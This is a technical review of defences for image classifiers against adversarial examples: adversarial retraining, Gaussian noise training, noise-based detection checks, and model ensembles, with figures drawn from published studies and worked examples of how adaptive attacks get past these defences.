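Stored images from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have a weakness as training data because both attacks stop at or just beyond the boundary between classes, where a tiny adjustment to the model puts the images back on the correct side. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool's image had a score of −0.02. If retraining raises the constant b by 0.03, that image scores 0.01 and the model classifies it correctly, but the clean image's distance from the boundary grows only from 0.200 to 0.206. If every image in a test set behaved like this, accuracy on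 the stored DeepFool images would rise from 0% to 100% while real robustness rose by only 3%. An FGSM image made with a budget of 0.30 has a score of −1.1, so the same adjustment would not come close to correcting it. A defender who wants robustness up to a given budget should therefore include images that use the whole budget.

These attacks also require very different amounts of computation. FGSM takes one gradient pass per image and 40-step PGD takes 40. On ten classes, DeepFool needs nine gradients per step, or 27 passes for three steps. A light Carlini-Wagner run with five values of c and 100 steps for each takes 500 passes. Using all four attacks on 1,000 images over ten rounds takes 5.68 million passes, 5 million of them for Carlini-Wagner. With the 20 values of c and 10,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner used in their comparison, the total would exceed 2 billion. Generating new images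 this way at every training step would be impractical. A defender who wants to train on Carlini-Wagner images has to store them, weaken the attack or do both.

Tramèr and colleagues offer a different reason for using several sources. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial images made on other, already trained networks to the training data. The model being trained cannot weaken those images by distorting its own gradient, because they do not depend on it. Bhat and colleagues' transfer results suggest why that should help. Their one-step network classified 98.55% of images correctly under its own attack but only 27.16% when the images came from the 8-step network.

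Tramèr and colleagues use an ensemble to supply training images, but a single model gives the answer at test time, so evidence for their method does not support Lin and colleagues' test-time ensemble. The retraining loop resembles Tramèr and colleagues' method in that its stored images come from a different model, but that model is an earlier version of the same network and probably shares many of its faults.

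### The share of clean images

The min-max objective contains no clean images, yet Bhat and colleagues' networks reached about 98% accuracy on clean MNIST images. On harder datasets, training only on adversarial images usually lowers clean accuracy more, so many defenders train on both clean and adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally.

Repeated retraining can unintentionally shrink the share of clean images in the training set. If each clean image has one noisy copy and four adversarial copies, clean images make up one sixth of the set, or about 17%. If the defender keeps all the adversarial images from five rounds, each clean image has 20 adversarial copies, and the clean share drops to 1 in 22, or under 5%. The newest adversarial images, which are the most relevant to the current model, make up only 4 in 22. The defender can prevent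 this by fixing the share of each kind of image in every batch and drawing at random from the stored sets. Otherwise, a change in accuracy between rounds may come from the changing mixture as much as from the added attacks.

### When to stop

Lin and colleagues stop each round of training after three epochs. The training loss falls with every epoch, but the loss on held-out validation images hardly improves after the third. Stopping there is a standard precaution against ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training images that do not help with new ones.

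Adversarial training suffers from a more persistent form of the problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it develops gradually and also affects models trained with many-step attacks. The attack still works and the gradients may be fully informative, but the model has learned to resist changes to the particular images it trained on.

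Clean accuracy and accuracy on stored adversarial images can both hide this decline. The defender needs to attack held-out images afresh with each new version of the model, record the accuracy and keep the version that did best. This is necessary even with short rounds, because ten rounds of three epochs still show the model the same underlying photographs 30 times, each time with new changes added. The images used to choose the best version, or to decide that the loop has reached its robustness target, should also be separate from those used for the final result. If the loop is checked after every round and stops at the first good score, that score will sometimes be due to luck.

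Soft labels may reduce robust overfitting. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) attribute this overfitting to one-hot labels, which train a model to be completely certain even on attacked images. They observed that robust models tend to give smoother probabilities that better match how often the models are right, and they designed a training method that produces soft labels based on this observation. *LTD* (2021) also replaces one-hot labels in adversarial training. It reports a robust accuracy of 42.08% on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, about 4% better than earlier results with the same network design.

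These results give some support to Lin and colleagues' decision to soften the labels, but they don't test that version of label softening. Wu and colleagues' labels come from self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions, so they can differ from image to image and change during training. A fixed α doesn't allow that variation. Neither paper's result depends on an adversary class, either. Testing whether the fixed labels help would require training the same model with one-hot labels and comparing the two under fresh attacks.

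## Adding Gaussian noise to the training data

Lin and colleagues' loop first trains on clean images and copies with Gaussian noise. To make a noisy copy, the defender draws a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to that value and keeps the original label. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so making the copies takes no gradient passes. It is less clear how much robustness they add.

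### The argument for noise

Zantedeschi and colleagues start from a weakness of adversarial training. An adversarial example usually hardens the model in one direction per image, which leaves an attacker all the other directions to search. They argue that noisy copies explore many directions. They also argue that Gaussian noise teaches the model to lower its confidence gradually with distance from a training image, which they say uniform noise does not do. Their training objective is

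min over θ of E[ J(x + z, y; θ) ],  with every entry of z drawn from N(0, σ²)

Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst permitted change to each image. Training with Gaussian noise instead minimizes the average loss over random changes, and a defender can estimate that average from a few draws per image. But a model can do well on average and still fail on changes that random draws almost never produce.

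To illustrate the idea, Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a small network on two toy datasets of points in a plane. The network's confidence changed more smoothly when it was trained with Gaussian noise than with FGSM examples or uniform noise. However, a handful of random draws covers the directions around a point in two dimensions, but not in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

The claim about confidence is also weaker than it sounds. Every noisy copy keeps a one-hot label, so training favours lower confidence only where noisy copies of different classes overlap. Suppose the training set holds one image from each of two classes, separated by an L2 distance of 6, and σ is 0.3. The best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. Its confidence rises from 50% at the boundary to 99% within a distance of 0.07, so it is above 99% over nearly the whole distance between the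 images. The more useful effect of the noise is that it favours a boundary far from both images.

### The 2017 results

Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ten noisy copies of each image, using σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. One version of the defence also used bounded ReLUs to cap each unit's output at 1, so that a small change to the image cannot keep growing from layer to layer.

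In one white-box test, they repeated small FGSM steps until the label changed. The table of results doesn't name the dataset, which is probably MNIST. The size of the change is relative to the L2 norm of the image:

| Training | Accuracy | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.07% | 0.202 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06% | 0.152 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44% | 0.226 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.96% | 0.440 |
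| Gaussian noise and bounded ReLUs | 69.56% | 0.471 |

The accuracy column is hard to interpret without a stated cut-off. The last column is more informative, showing that the attack needed a change more than twice as large with noise added to the training data.

For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the accuracies in the paper's tables are for images made on a different, undefended network. On MNIST, training with noise raised accuracy on these Carlini-Wagner images from 93.10% to 97.87%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.79% to 76.61%, and the result for DeepFool images was similar. Noise did help against transferred FGSM images on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 51.55% to 59.96%. The undefended CIFAR-10 network therefore did better against two of the four attacks this report covers, although Zantedeschi and colleagues write that their methods consistently made the CIFAR-10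 model more robust than the other defences did.

They also measured the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST test images, as a sign of how smooth the model is. It fell from 0.0609 for the undefended network to 0.0244 with noise, but was 0.0753 with both noise and bounded ReLUs. A short gradient is weak evidence, since it can also result from gradient masking.

### Long noise with a short reach

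Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically has an L2 length of σ√n in an image with n pixel values. For MNIST and σ = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, which is larger than most of the adversarial changes in the earlier sections. But along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so it typically moves the image by only about 0.1. The total length is much larger because it combines small movements in 784 perpendicular directions.

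FGSM with a budget of 0.1 can change a linear score much more than noise of the same L2 length. If the score sums 784 pixel values, each weighted +1 or −1, FGSM makes a change of length 2.8 and lowers the score by 78.4. Noise of that length typically changes the score by 2.8, up or down, so a random draw would have to land 28 standard deviations from its mean to match FGSM. Noise covers many directions only in that each noisy copy moves slightly in all of them.

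Small movements can still affect training. Let s be a linear score with weights w, and let ℓ(s) be the loss. For small σ, the average loss over the noise is approximately

E[ℓ] ≈ ℓ(s) + ½ · σ² · ℓ″(s) · ‖w‖₂²

where ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss. The second term penalises large weights, and smaller weights for the same score mean a more distant boundary. The two-pixel classifier, with weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, has a cross-entropy loss of 0.313 on the clean image. Noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.025 to this on average. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.241, nearly ten times as much, and the gap generally widens as the number of pixels grows. The curvature also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the pressure from noise fades during training.

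### From error rate to distance

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance r. A noisy copy crosses it if the noise moves the image by more than r in that direction, so

error rate under noise = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For the two-pixel image, r is 0.2, so with σ = 0.1 the error rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Turning the formula round gives the distance from the error rate. With σ = 0.1:

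| Error rate under noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

The distance between the noisy copies and the original image depends on the number of pixels, which does not appear in the formula. In the CIFAR-10 example in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), where the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, the copies typically lie 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. A model can therefore classify 99 out of 100 visibly grainy copies correctly and still make a mistake after a change too small to see.

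Training with Gaussian noise protects even less against an L-infinity attacker. If the boundary depends equally on all 784 pixel values, the attacker can cover an L2 distance of 0.23 by changing each value by about 0.008, or 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. To withstand a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a model whose boundary also depends equally on all pixel values needs that boundary to be 1.74 away. At σ = 0.1, that is over 17 standard deviations, or fewer than one error in 10⁶⁰ noisy copies. The model would classify every noisy training image correctly long before the boundary was that far away, so training would have little left to correct.

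Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely the formula holds for them. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For networks with ordinary or noise training, most images lay close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training improved tolerance more and adversarial training improved distance more. Ford and colleagues describe the gain in adversarial robustness from noise training as moderate.

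For a single image, the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

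The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, if the model's error rate under noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within the formula's distance of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as this limit allows. The guarantee does not extend to clean images, and Ford and colleagues found an exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small changes better but did no better under noise.

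Accuracy under Gaussian noise can also serve as a check on other defences, and measuring it requires only forward passes. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already shown to work by spoiling the gradient, and none improved accuracy under noise. If the boundary appears much farther away when measured by attacks but accuracy under noise has not changed, the attacks may be failing, although the MNIST exception shows that this is not certain.

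Networks trained with Gaussian noise can still misclassify many noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The network had overfitted to the underlying photographs rather than to the noise, since they drew new noise for every batch.

More data may help with that. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task on which they could approximate training on unlimited data. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they restricted the attacker to images that the task could produce. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult. This is the most favourable result for noise alone, but a defender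 with 50,000 photographs does not have unlimited data.

### Carlini and Wagner's reply

Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed only that an attacker would have to make changes large enough to see. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this claim by running their own L2 attack, unmodified, on the defended network. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with the same noise levels. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, trying to make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class.

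The attack succeeded on every image, but it had no budget, so the average L2 distances are more useful. They also separate the two parts of the defence:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLUs only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Training with Gaussian noise alone increased the distance between original and adversarial images by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. Bounded ReLUs increased it by 5% or less, and had no clear effect on networks already trained with noise. Carlini and Wagner found the adversarial images no easier to spot than those for an undefended network, and they note that adversarial training increases the distance by much more.

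The 30% contrasts with the doubling that Zantedeschi and colleagues measured with repeated FGSM steps. The two experiments used different distance measures and separately built networks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the difference is probably because FGSM steps are a poor way to find the nearest error and so overstated the benefit of noise. Even the distances in Carlini and Wagner's table are upper estimates, since an attacker who doesn't care which wrong class results can usually find a closer error.

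### Noise before an FGSM step

Noise has a stronger record in combination with adversarial examples. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, propose a one-step training method called N-FGSM. It adds noise to the image first and computes the FGSM step from the noisy image:

x′ = x + z + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + z, y))

By default, each entry of z is drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, and α equals ε. The method does not clip the result back to within ε of the clean image. It resembles Schwinn and colleagues' training method, but its noise can be up to twice as large.

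On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues tested each model with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.41% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start within the budget | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| 10-step PGD | 80.71% | 51.33% |

Plain FGSM training suffered catastrophic overfitting. At 16/255, FGSM training from a random start did too, while N-FGSM kept 27.67% robust accuracy and 10-step PGD training kept 32.22%. AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, lowered N-FGSM's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.12% to 44.36%, so most of the measured robustness was real.

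Neither the noise nor the FGSM step was enough alone. Training on noise without the FGSM step protected the model only against small perturbation budgets, and using a larger FGSM step without noise left robust accuracy at zero. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, so a single step continues to find harmful changes to the input throughout training.

The noise has to be large enough relative to the FGSM step. With uniform noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave a robust accuracy of 49.68%, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. The shape of the noise distribution mattered much less. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the default uniform noise gave practically the same accuracy, 48.34%. This counts against Zantedeschi and colleagues' argument for preferring Gaussian noise, at least when an FGSM step follows the noise.

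We can't assume that these gains carry over to Lin and colleagues' loop, because N-FGSM puts the noise and the attack into the same image, whereas the loop trains on noisy copies and adversarial copies separately. N-FGSM also fixes a fault of one-step attacks, while the loop can use attacks with many steps. In the table, 10-step PGD training without added noise did better than N-FGSM with it. Noise also did not prevent robust overfitting. On a longer training schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy peaked at 48.48% but fell to 36.56% by the end of training.

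### Noise alongside FGSM images

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an MNIST experiment that matches the loop more closely. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and a version of AlexNet, on the 60,000 clean images plus 20,000 altered ones. The altered images all had Gaussian noise in one series and were all FGSM images in another. Each series covered 24 perturbation sizes, with L2 norms from 0.5 to 12.

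The test set of FGSM images covered the same 24 sizes. Models trained with noise never exceeded 40% accuracy on this set, at any noise level. Models trained with FGSM images of moderate size, from 4 to 8.5 for LeNet-5 and from 4 to 10.5 for AlexNet, exceeded 80%. If every pixel moves by the same amount, sizes of 4 and 8.5 correspond to about 0.14 and 0.30 per pixel. Training with noise did raise AlexNet's accuracy on noisy test images, from below 90% to nearly 100%.

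For the combined experiment, Wang and colleagues built 36 training sets, one for each pairing of six noise levels with six FGSM levels, including zero. Each set had 1,000 noisy and 1,000 FGSM images per digit. They report that the combination significantly improved accuracy on FGSM images. Given the results of the separate series, most of that improvement probably came from the FGSM training images.

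The 80% needs caution because the test images appear to be one benchmark shared by all the models. If so, nobody attacked each retrained model through its own gradient, and a high score may show that the model has learned to recognise a familiar pattern, as with the stored images in the retraining loop. Because both training and testing used FGSM, the study also cannot show whether either kind of image helps against PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

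### Noise with smoothed labels

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) makes the boldest claim for noise. It reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Gaussian noise and smoothed labels, but no adversarial examples, reached over 73% accuracy against iterative attacks, compared with 64% for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

The smoothing was extreme. Label smoothing spreads a share α of the target probability evenly over all the classes. With α = 0.95 and ten classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.145 and every other class gets 0.095. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is only 0.42 above the rest.

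To explain why this might help, Shafahi and colleagues estimate the L-infinity distance to an error by dividing the gap between two logits by the L1 norm of the gap's gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). For the two-pixel classifier, this estimate is 1/7, which is exact. Smoothing alone shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient, so the estimated distance doesn't grow. When they added noise, the gradient shrank much more, and the estimated distance grew.

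Their MNIST experiments tested the parts separately. The attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, and the white-box figures are for an attack on the cross-entropy loss. For the black-box figures, the attack images came from an undefended network:

| Training | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, σ = 0.5 | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| Label smoothing only, α = 0.2 | 0.00% | 29.33% |
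| Both | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Noise training trailed adversarial training by 82 points under the white-box attack but by only about seven on transferred images, so a test with transferred images alone would have missed most of the gap. The combination did far better than either part, but still clearly worse than adversarial training.

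The 73% for CIFAR-10 is also a black-box figure, because Shafahi and colleagues made the attack images on a publicly available adversarially trained network. When they attacked the classifier through its own gradient, using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 43.00% with a cross-entropy attack and 41.29% with an attack on the logits. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 45.84% and 46.90% under the corresponding attacks. The classifier was therefore slightly less robust than that network in the white-box setting, although its clean accuracy was higher (92.88% against 87.25%).

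More thorough attacks lowered accuracy further. Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 against a related model, trained with noise and a penalty on large logits. Its accuracy fell from 52.30% to 40.94%, and they acknowledge that under the longer attack it was less robust than the adversarially trained network. The attacker's choice of loss also mattered. One model with smoothed labels and heavy noise kept 46.82% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy but only 19.27% when it used the logits, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

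In Lin and colleagues' loop, the soft labels are for the stored adversarial images, and they assign probability to an adversary class instead of spreading it evenly. These experiments therefore do not show that the loop's noisy copies and soft labels reinforce each other.

### Choosing the noise and testing whether it helps

The standard deviation of the noise, σ, should be somewhat larger than the L-infinity budget, ε, on the same pixel scale. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, white-box accuracy rose from 15.59% at σ = 0.1 to 76.81% at σ = 0.5, then fell to 66.34% at σ = 0.7. N-FGSM's default σ is about 1.15ε, which is 0.036 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues used values from about 0.08 to 0.16 on that dataset, and raising σ from 0.08 to 0.16 lowered one model's clean accuracy from 92.88% to 87.81%. Because these ranges are wide, a defender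 has to try several values on held-out images.

Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range reduces the effective noise level. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or white, so clipping removes about half of the random changes. With σ = 0.3, the typical L2 norm of the noise drops from 8.4 to about 5.9. A report of the noise level should therefore include the pixel scale and whether the noisy images were clipped.

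The share of noisy images has varied just as much. Zantedeschi and colleagues added ten noisy copies of each image, which made up about 91% of their training set, while Wang and colleagues' noisy images made up 25%. Drawing new noise for every batch takes almost no extra computation and avoids storing copies. Ford and colleagues also drew a new σ for each image, between zero and a maximum, so the network trained on nearly clean images as well as very noisy ones. This seems a sensible default, because the model has to work on both.

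Defenders should also check whether training on noise lowers accuracy on other kinds of altered images. It raised the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with artificial fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast.

To find out whether noise deserves credit for a gain, the defender needs four models:

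- one with ordinary training,
- one with noisy copies only,
- one with adversarial retraining only,
- one with both.

Adding noisy copies also lengthens training and reduces the share of adversarial images. The two models trained without noise should therefore get extra clean copies, so that all comparisons involve the same number of weight updates and the same share of adversarial images. The evaluator then generates new attacks on each trained model using that model's own gradient. The contribution of noise to the full defence is the difference between the model with both noise and adversarial retraining and the model with adversarial retraining only. Comparing noise alone with ordinary training doesn't measure this contribution, since N-FGSM shows that noise can greatly improve training with a one-step attack even when it has little effect by itself.

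Small differences in robust accuracy need to be confirmed with repeated training runs. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone gives each model's accuracy a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate samples is about 0.7 points. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces this error, but random variation in training adds to it, so a one-point gain from a single pair of models is not good evidence that the noise helped.

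## Combining predictions at test time

Retraining and noisy training images both change the model's weights. The last part of the method leaves the weights alone and changes how the system turns predictions into an answer. Three quite different designs go by the name "ensemble":

- In an agreement check, one model classifies the image and a noisy copy of it, and the system flags the image if the two labels differ.
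- In a model ensemble, several models classify the same image, and the system averages their outputs or takes a vote.
- In randomized smoothing, one model classifies hundreds or thousands of noisy copies, and the most common label wins.

Lin, Njilla and Xiong use an agreement check in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*, so good results for model ensembles or smoothing don't carry over to their method.

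### Comparing an image with a noisy copy

An agreement check needs only two forward passes per image. Lin and colleagues tested whether noise can undo an attack by adding Gaussian noise to 100 adversarial images and repeating this 30 times. With a perturbation of 0.01, the noise cut the attacks' success by 14% for FGSM and 20% for BIM. With a perturbation of 0.05, it cut their success by 6% and 14%, respectively.

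A cut of 14% could mean 14 percentage points or 14% of the original success rate. If all 100 images fooled the model without noise, the two readings agree, and even the largest cut, 20%, left four in five attacks working. If only 50 did, a relative cut of 14% would be 7 images. The 30 repeats average out the randomness in the noise but not in the choice of images, so the 20% figure has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points.

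The noise level is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues give a variance of 0.01, which means a standard deviation σ of 0.1, ten times the smaller perturbation. But people often confuse variance with standard deviation, and differing software conventions make this easier. NumPy's function for normal noise takes a standard deviation, while scikit-image's takes a variance, with 0.01 as the default. A replication should therefore try both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01.

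The most serious limitation is that the attacks did not account for the noise. They targeted the model's prediction for a noise-free image, so nothing in their objective favored images that still fool the model after noise is added.

### False alarms and missed attacks

The flat-boundary formula for the error rate under noise, Φ(−r/σ), also gives the check's rate of false alarms on a clean image. By the same reasoning, noise carries an adversarial image at an L2 distance d past the boundary back to the correct side with probability Φ(−d/σ), and the check flags it. For the two-pixel image, r is 0.2:

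| σ | Clean image flagged | Attack 0.02 past the boundary flagged | Attack 0.2 past the boundary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | 34% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 42% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 46% | 15.9% |

With a single noisy copy, the check never catches more than half of the attacks, however much noise the defender adds. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 images out of 10,000 are attacks that lie 0.02 past the boundary, the check at σ = 0.1 flags about 42 of them and about 225 of the 9,900 clean images.

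Using more copies helps against attacks that barely cross the boundary. If the system makes ten noisy copies and flags the image when any of them disagrees, it catches 99.6% of attacks that are 0.02 past the boundary, but false alarms rise to 21% of clean images. It also flags 21% of attacks that are 0.2 past the boundary, so the check doesn't distinguish those attacks from clean images.

To get that far, the attacker has to move the image by 0.4 instead of 0.2. This helps the defender when the attacker's budget is tight, but the budget is often not tight. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed an average L2 change of only about a tenth of the largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows.

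The attacker may also get several tries. If the system draws new noise for each submission, an image that it flags 42% of the time has a 93% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

### Breaking a noise-based detector

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tests a more refined detector by Roth and colleagues (2019). The detector measures the predicted class's lead over every other class, both on the original image and averaged over many noisy copies. It rejects the image if noise shrinks the lead too much. Roth and colleagues claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

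Stock attacks are easy for such a detector to spot. Carlini-Wagner images stop close to the boundary, where noise readily changes the label. PGD keeps raising the loss, so its images end up with unnaturally high confidence in the wrong class. The re-test avoided both problems by choosing a clean image xₜ from another class and using PGD to copy its logits:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images, and only 10% in a version that combined ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged its objective over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on clean images.

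These results are for a standard network. Copying another image's logits is harder when the classifier is adversarially trained, and the re-test does not establish how well the detector would work with such a model. An agreement check might therefore be harder to fool on a retrained model than on a standard one, but Lin and colleagues' experiment can't show that because its attacks didn't account for the noise.

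### Averaging an attack over the noise

Random noise can also make a defence look strong by confusing the attack. A gradient computed from one noisy copy may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over m random draws at every step of the attack:

g = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x′ + zᵢ, y)

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using g and draws new noise for the next step. An attack on the agreement check would also include the noise-free prediction. For a chosen wrong class t, it could minimise

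J(x′, t) + (1/m) · Σᵢ J(x′ + zᵢ, t)

so that the model gives the same wrong label with and without noise. The evaluator should test the finished image on fresh noise and report how often it gets through.

An attack on a defence that averages predictions has to do the averaging at each step. Mixup inference, another defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the logits. Its designers ran several PGD attacks separately and then averaged the adversarial images, which left an accuracy of roughly 57%. The re-test averaged over the blends at each step instead, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the 42.5% that the underlying model scored without the defence.

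An attack that averages gradients over 100 draws at each of 400 steps takes 40,000 gradient passes per image, a thousand times as many as 40-step PGD. This gives evaluators a reason to use too few draws, which makes the defence look better than it is.

### What several models have in common

Combining several models reduces ordinary errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. Their adversarial examples overlap more than their ordinary errors do, because models trained on the same images learn to use many of the same features. A change that fools one model therefore often pushes the others towards an error too.

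Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, measured how much attacks on different networks overlap on CIFAR-10. They attacked pairs of adversarially trained networks separately with PGD and computed the cosine of the angle between the two resulting changes to the image, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was between 0.24 and 0.51 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, depending on the training method, and between 0.20 and 0.44 for networks trained with different methods. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional image space would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

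A linear example shows why this limits an ensemble. Take N linear models that give an image the same score, each with a weight vector of length 1, and let c be the cosine between any two of these vectors. Averaging the models multiplies the L2 distance to an error by

√( N / (1 + (N − 1)·c) )

Ten models would increase the distance by a factor of 3.2 if c = 0, 1.9 if c = 0.2, and only 1.3 if c = 0.5. Adding more models cannot raise the factor above 1/√c, which is 1.4 for c = 0.5. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide.

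In an early example of the problem, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a limit of 0.25 to attack an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on MNIST. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. A single network's error rate was 89.4%, so the other eleven gave practically no protection.

### Attacking the average of ten models

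A more optimistic result comes from Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ensembles of ten networks and averaged the probabilities. In one version the members differed only in their random starting weights, and in another Gaussian noise in the training data also set them apart. Strauss and colleagues attacked each ensemble twice, once with the gradient of a single member and once with the average of all ten members' loss gradients. The figures are accuracies under attack:

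| Dataset, training and attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, FGSM | 37.91% | 61.00% | 45.17% |
| MNIST, ordinary, BIM | 9.06% | 65.18% | 88.75% |
| MNIST, noise, FGSM | 55.87% | 78.16% | 70.43% |
| MNIST, noise, BIM | 54.29% | 91.52% | 97.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, FGSM | 17.78% | 45.38% | 33.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, BIM | 11.92% | 52.32% | 68.26% |
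| CIFAR-10, noise, FGSM | 29.66% | 60.97% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10, noise, BIM | 30.76% | 67.35% | 72.77% |

The noise-trained ensembles look best, and they are close to Lin and colleagues' combination of noise and several predictions. But the BIM results are a reason for caution, because an attack that uses all ten models should do at least as well as one that uses a single model, and here it did worse every time. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the members' gradients might point towards different maxima and block each other.

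The settings made that more likely. On MNIST, BIM took eight steps of 0.025 with a budget of 0.2, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. The same was true on CIFAR-10, with eight steps of 0.0025 and a budget of 0.02. There were no extra steps to make up for a change of direction. The budgets were also smaller than for FGSM (0.3 and 0.03), so accuracies under the two attacks aren't directly comparable.

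The average gradient was also the wrong one for this ensemble. Let pᵢ be member i's probability for the correct class and Jᵢ its cross-entropy loss. The ensemble uses the average probability, and the gradient of the loss for that average is

( Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇Jᵢ ) / ( Σᵢ pᵢ )

The correct weights give most weight to the members that still classify the image correctly. A plain average weights all members equally, so the attack wastes effort on members that are already wrong. For example, two members in a two-class problem might have scores that change equally fast with the input, but one assigns the correct class a probability of p = 0.9 and the other p = 0.1. The size of each loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so in a plain average the member that is already fooled contributes 90% of the total gradient size. With the correct weights, the two members contribute equally.

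Strauss and colleagues also found that an ensemble did better than adversarial training, but their adversarially trained network was weak. It scored 35.86% on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, whereas Madry and colleagues' network scored 93.20% under 40-step PGD with the same budget. Averaging the ensemble's predictions also improved accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, from 79.84% to 84.48% with ordinary training and from 71.60% to 76.87% when training with noise.

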